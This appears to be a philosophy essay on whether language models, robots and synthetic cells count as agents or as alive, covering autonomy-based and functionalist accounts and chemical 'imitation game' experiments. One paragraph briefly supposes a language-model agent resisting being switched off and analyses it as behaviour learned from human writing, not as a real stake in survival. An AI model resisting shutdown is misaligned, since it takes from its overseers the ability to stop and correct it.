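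A model fails the normativity condition because its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and because its mistakes do not threaten its existence. Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in models that can find their own errors when asked but never do so unprompted. That sign has become less reliable, since developers now train models to reason at length, and these models often correct themselves partway through an answer. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this habit also came from training. They already accept that training gives a model's output the structure of purposeful behaviour, but deny that there is a purpose behind it.

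They judge the model less harshly on asymmetry. It responds to its own earlier output as well as to prompts, and tools and planning methods give it more influence over what happens next. They compare the model without these additions to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. The comparison slightly strengthens the case for the model's agency, because Leonard is clearly an agent. A lack of memory therefore cannot rule out a language model, so the argument against its agency has to rest on the other two conditions.

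Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models count as agents on a functionalist view. They think some functionalist views are too generous, because not every output of a system is an action. Their own conclusion depends on the premises that an agent must produce itself and its norms, and that training cannot give a model norms of its own.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that algorithms can only imitate agency, however large they become. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

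- **Self-manufacture.** A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and these maintain the conditions in which it can make more. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come from someone else.
- **Embodiment.** Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, the DNA contains the code for the enzymes that read the DNA, so the two can't be separated.
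- **A large world.** Organisms face problems that are ambiguous and badly defined, while everything an algorithm deals with already has a definition.

Jaeger grants that programs can simulate self-producing networks, which researchers have known for decades. To conclude that such a program would not be an agent, he has to assume that simulated self-production is not real self-production. This is plausible for metabolism, since a simulated stomach digests nothing. But a simulated calculator does add, so the dispute is about whether acting is more like digesting or adding. Jaeger answers that symbols in a computer have meaning only because living agents use them, so an algorithm by itself can't do anything meaningful. He also cites mathematical arguments that no algorithm can simulate an organism completely. Even if those arguments are correct, what the simulation leaves out might not be necessary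 for agency.

Jaeger's point about the large world applies better to a program sorting a fixed set of data than to a language-model agent that edits real files and runs into errors nobody foresaw. Jaeger thinks even a robot body would not help, because the software would still be separate from the hardware. But a pothole can tip a robot over even if its software cannot represent potholes, and a robot that learns from the fall has learned something about the world outside its program.

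Jaeger also says that the natural agency of living things does not require thought or intention. If so, a system without natural agency might still act for reasons. In nature, agency without intention presumably came first. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. This history would explain how people came to act for reasons, but it would not show that a machine must develop that ability in the same way.

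### Goals that do not come from survival

People often act on goals that have nothing to do with staying alive. A hunger striker is certainly an agent, yet she deliberately harms the body that maintains her. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice in nature as a way of helping relatives and offspring, and human suicide as a curious exception. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer, which is that a person's habits and commitments can also maintain themselves. They support one another and together make up an identity that the person's actions keep going. The hunger striker starves herself to preserve the identity she has chosen.

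This answer makes it harder to exclude machines. Suppose a robot strengthens its memory of a route each time it takes that route, and forgets unused routes. Its habit of taking a route lasts only because the robot keeps using it. If enough such habits depended on one another, the robot could have norms that nobody had programmed, although its body came from a factory. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that roboticists explore this possibility. They regard life as sufficient for agency in the right circumstances, but not necessary.

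Engineers could also try to build a robot that maintained its body. It might collect sunlight, replace its worn wheels and print new parts. It would still need outside materials, as organisms do. Humans, for example, can't make vitamin C and have to eat it. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a robot as an agent, and its self-maintenance would remove what Farnsworth considers the main obstacle to free will in robots. Jaeger probably would not accept the robot as an agent if an ordinary computer controlled it.

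However, it would be strange if self-repair alone determined whether a robot is an agent. Suppose two hospital robots run the same program to deliver medicine, but one replaces its own wheels and the other relies on a technician. They take the same routes for the same internal reasons, and both find another way when a corridor is blocked. If agents must maintain themselves, only the first robot's deliveries count as actions, even though the robots differ only in who replaces their wheels.

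A functional account avoids this result by classifying a state by what it does. A stored destination that controls where a robot goes works as a goal, whoever put it there. This reply works against Jaeger's complaint that an algorithm's goals come from outside, a version of the objection to motives that a designer installed. It works less well against Barandiaran and colleagues, who ask what a system's continued existence depends on now, not how it began. By their test, a bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch yesterday would count as an agent.

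Those who think agents must maintain themselves can object to the functional account that nothing matters to a delivery robot. If it takes medicine to the wrong ward, the patient suffers but the robot does not. This difference is important, but it may affect only what is at stake for an agent, not whether something is an agent. For example, a clerk who doesn't care about her job still acts when she files a letter.

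Resisting being switched off would not by itself give a language-model agent a stake in survival. A model's file does not decay when the model is not running, so switching it off does not harm it the way starvation harms a cell. The model may resist because it has learned from human writing that characters in its position try to stay alive.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also argues from life, but his conclusion is about consciousness, which he thinks may depend on being alive. That would make a conscious computer unlikely. Someone could agree with him and still hold that a computer can act, unless acting requires consciousness.

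### Living cells as judges

If being alive is enough for at least a simple kind of agency, a test for life would be useful, but biologists do not agree on a definition of life. In *The imitation game*, Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues (2006) hoped to avoid defining life, as Turing had avoided defining thinking. They proposed using natural cells as judges of artificial ones, which they called "chells" (short for chemical cells).

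In their thought experiment, a chell and a natural cell sit in separate life-support systems. A second natural cell, the interrogator, exchanges signals with both through a screening device. The chell does well if the interrogator cannot distinguish it from a natural cell. As in Turing's game, appearance does not count, so a chell could be the size of a family car. It would not have to contain DNA either.

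The conversation might begin with quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a signal molecule and respond when enough builds up around them. This can help them coordinate behaviour that is worthwhile only in large numbers. A chell that passed this stage could go on to harder ones, in which the cells pushed against each other, swarmed together or exchanged genes. Cronin and colleagues thought the full game was beyond the technology of the time, so they planned a regular competition, modelled on one that had helped researchers improve their predictions of protein structure.

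Lentini, Yeh Martín and colleagues (2017) carried out a simple version in *Two-Way Chemical Communication between Artificial and Natural Cells*. Each synthetic cell had one gene for a receptor that detected the signal from the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* and another for an enzyme that made the reply. The synthetic cells scored 39 per cent for likeness to life because their replies reduced the number of bacterial genes with unusual activity by that proportion, from 175 to 107.

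The score uses only these totals, so it would be the same if the replies had corrected 80 genes and disturbed 12 others. Lentini and colleagues described the synthetic cells as closely resembling *V. fischeri* "under specific test conditions".

According to Damiano and Stano, the researchers also treated the score of 39 per cent as a rough stand-in for the ratio of components in the synthetic cells' gene-reading machinery to genes in a minimal living cell. The machinery has about 100 components, and a minimal cell needs about 200 genes. This ratio is about a half, which is not far from 39 per cent, but nothing in the experiment connects the two figures. The synthetic cells also did not make the machinery, which the researchers had put in ready-made.

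### Signalling without life

Bacteria have no beliefs about what is alive, so The Scientist's *Artificial Cells Talk to Real Ones* was wrong to report that the synthetic cells had "fooled real bacteria into thinking they're alive". A pump that released the same amount of the signal molecule at the same times would also score 39 per cent.

Other experiments confirm that signalling does not require life. In 2009 researchers enclosed a sugar-forming reaction in small capsules. Some of its products leaked out, combined with borate in the surrounding liquid and set off a response in the bacterium *Vibrio harveyi*, all without the capsules needing genes. Niederholtmeyer, Chaggan and Devaraj (2018), in *Communication and quorum sensing in non-living mimics of eukaryotic cells*, built porous capsules that exchanged protein signals, divided tasks and responded to how many others were nearby. They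 regarded these capsules as non-living.

The test can also miss life, because in its present form it detects only successful signalling. A living yeast cell that did not produce the right signal would presumably score no better than the synthetic cells that could not reply. Cronin and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming that all life uses familiar molecules, but a natural cell can recognise only the signals it has receptors for. Their test allows a relay to translate between the two cells, which would help, but the experimenter would then need to know what the unfamiliar cell was signalling.

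Later stages of the game would be more informative, because a cell that received a gene from its judge, used it and passed it on to its descendants would have to do much more than release a molecule. Damiano and Stano would still follow any such imitation test with a second step, in which investigators compare the candidate's organisation with that of a system that makes all its own components. Critics might object that this brings back the problem of defining life. Damiano and Stano answer that biologists understand single cells much better than anyone understands intelligence, so relying on a theory is less risky here than it would have been for Turing.

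An investigator could also test for self-maintenance by destroying some of the candidate's components, supplying only simple nutrients, and seeing whether it replaced what it had lost. This would still be a test of behaviour, but the behaviour would be rebuilding itself. A healthy bacterium replaces its proteins all the time. Lentini's synthetic cells could make two proteins but not the machinery that made them, so they would permanently stop making proteins once that machinery wore out.
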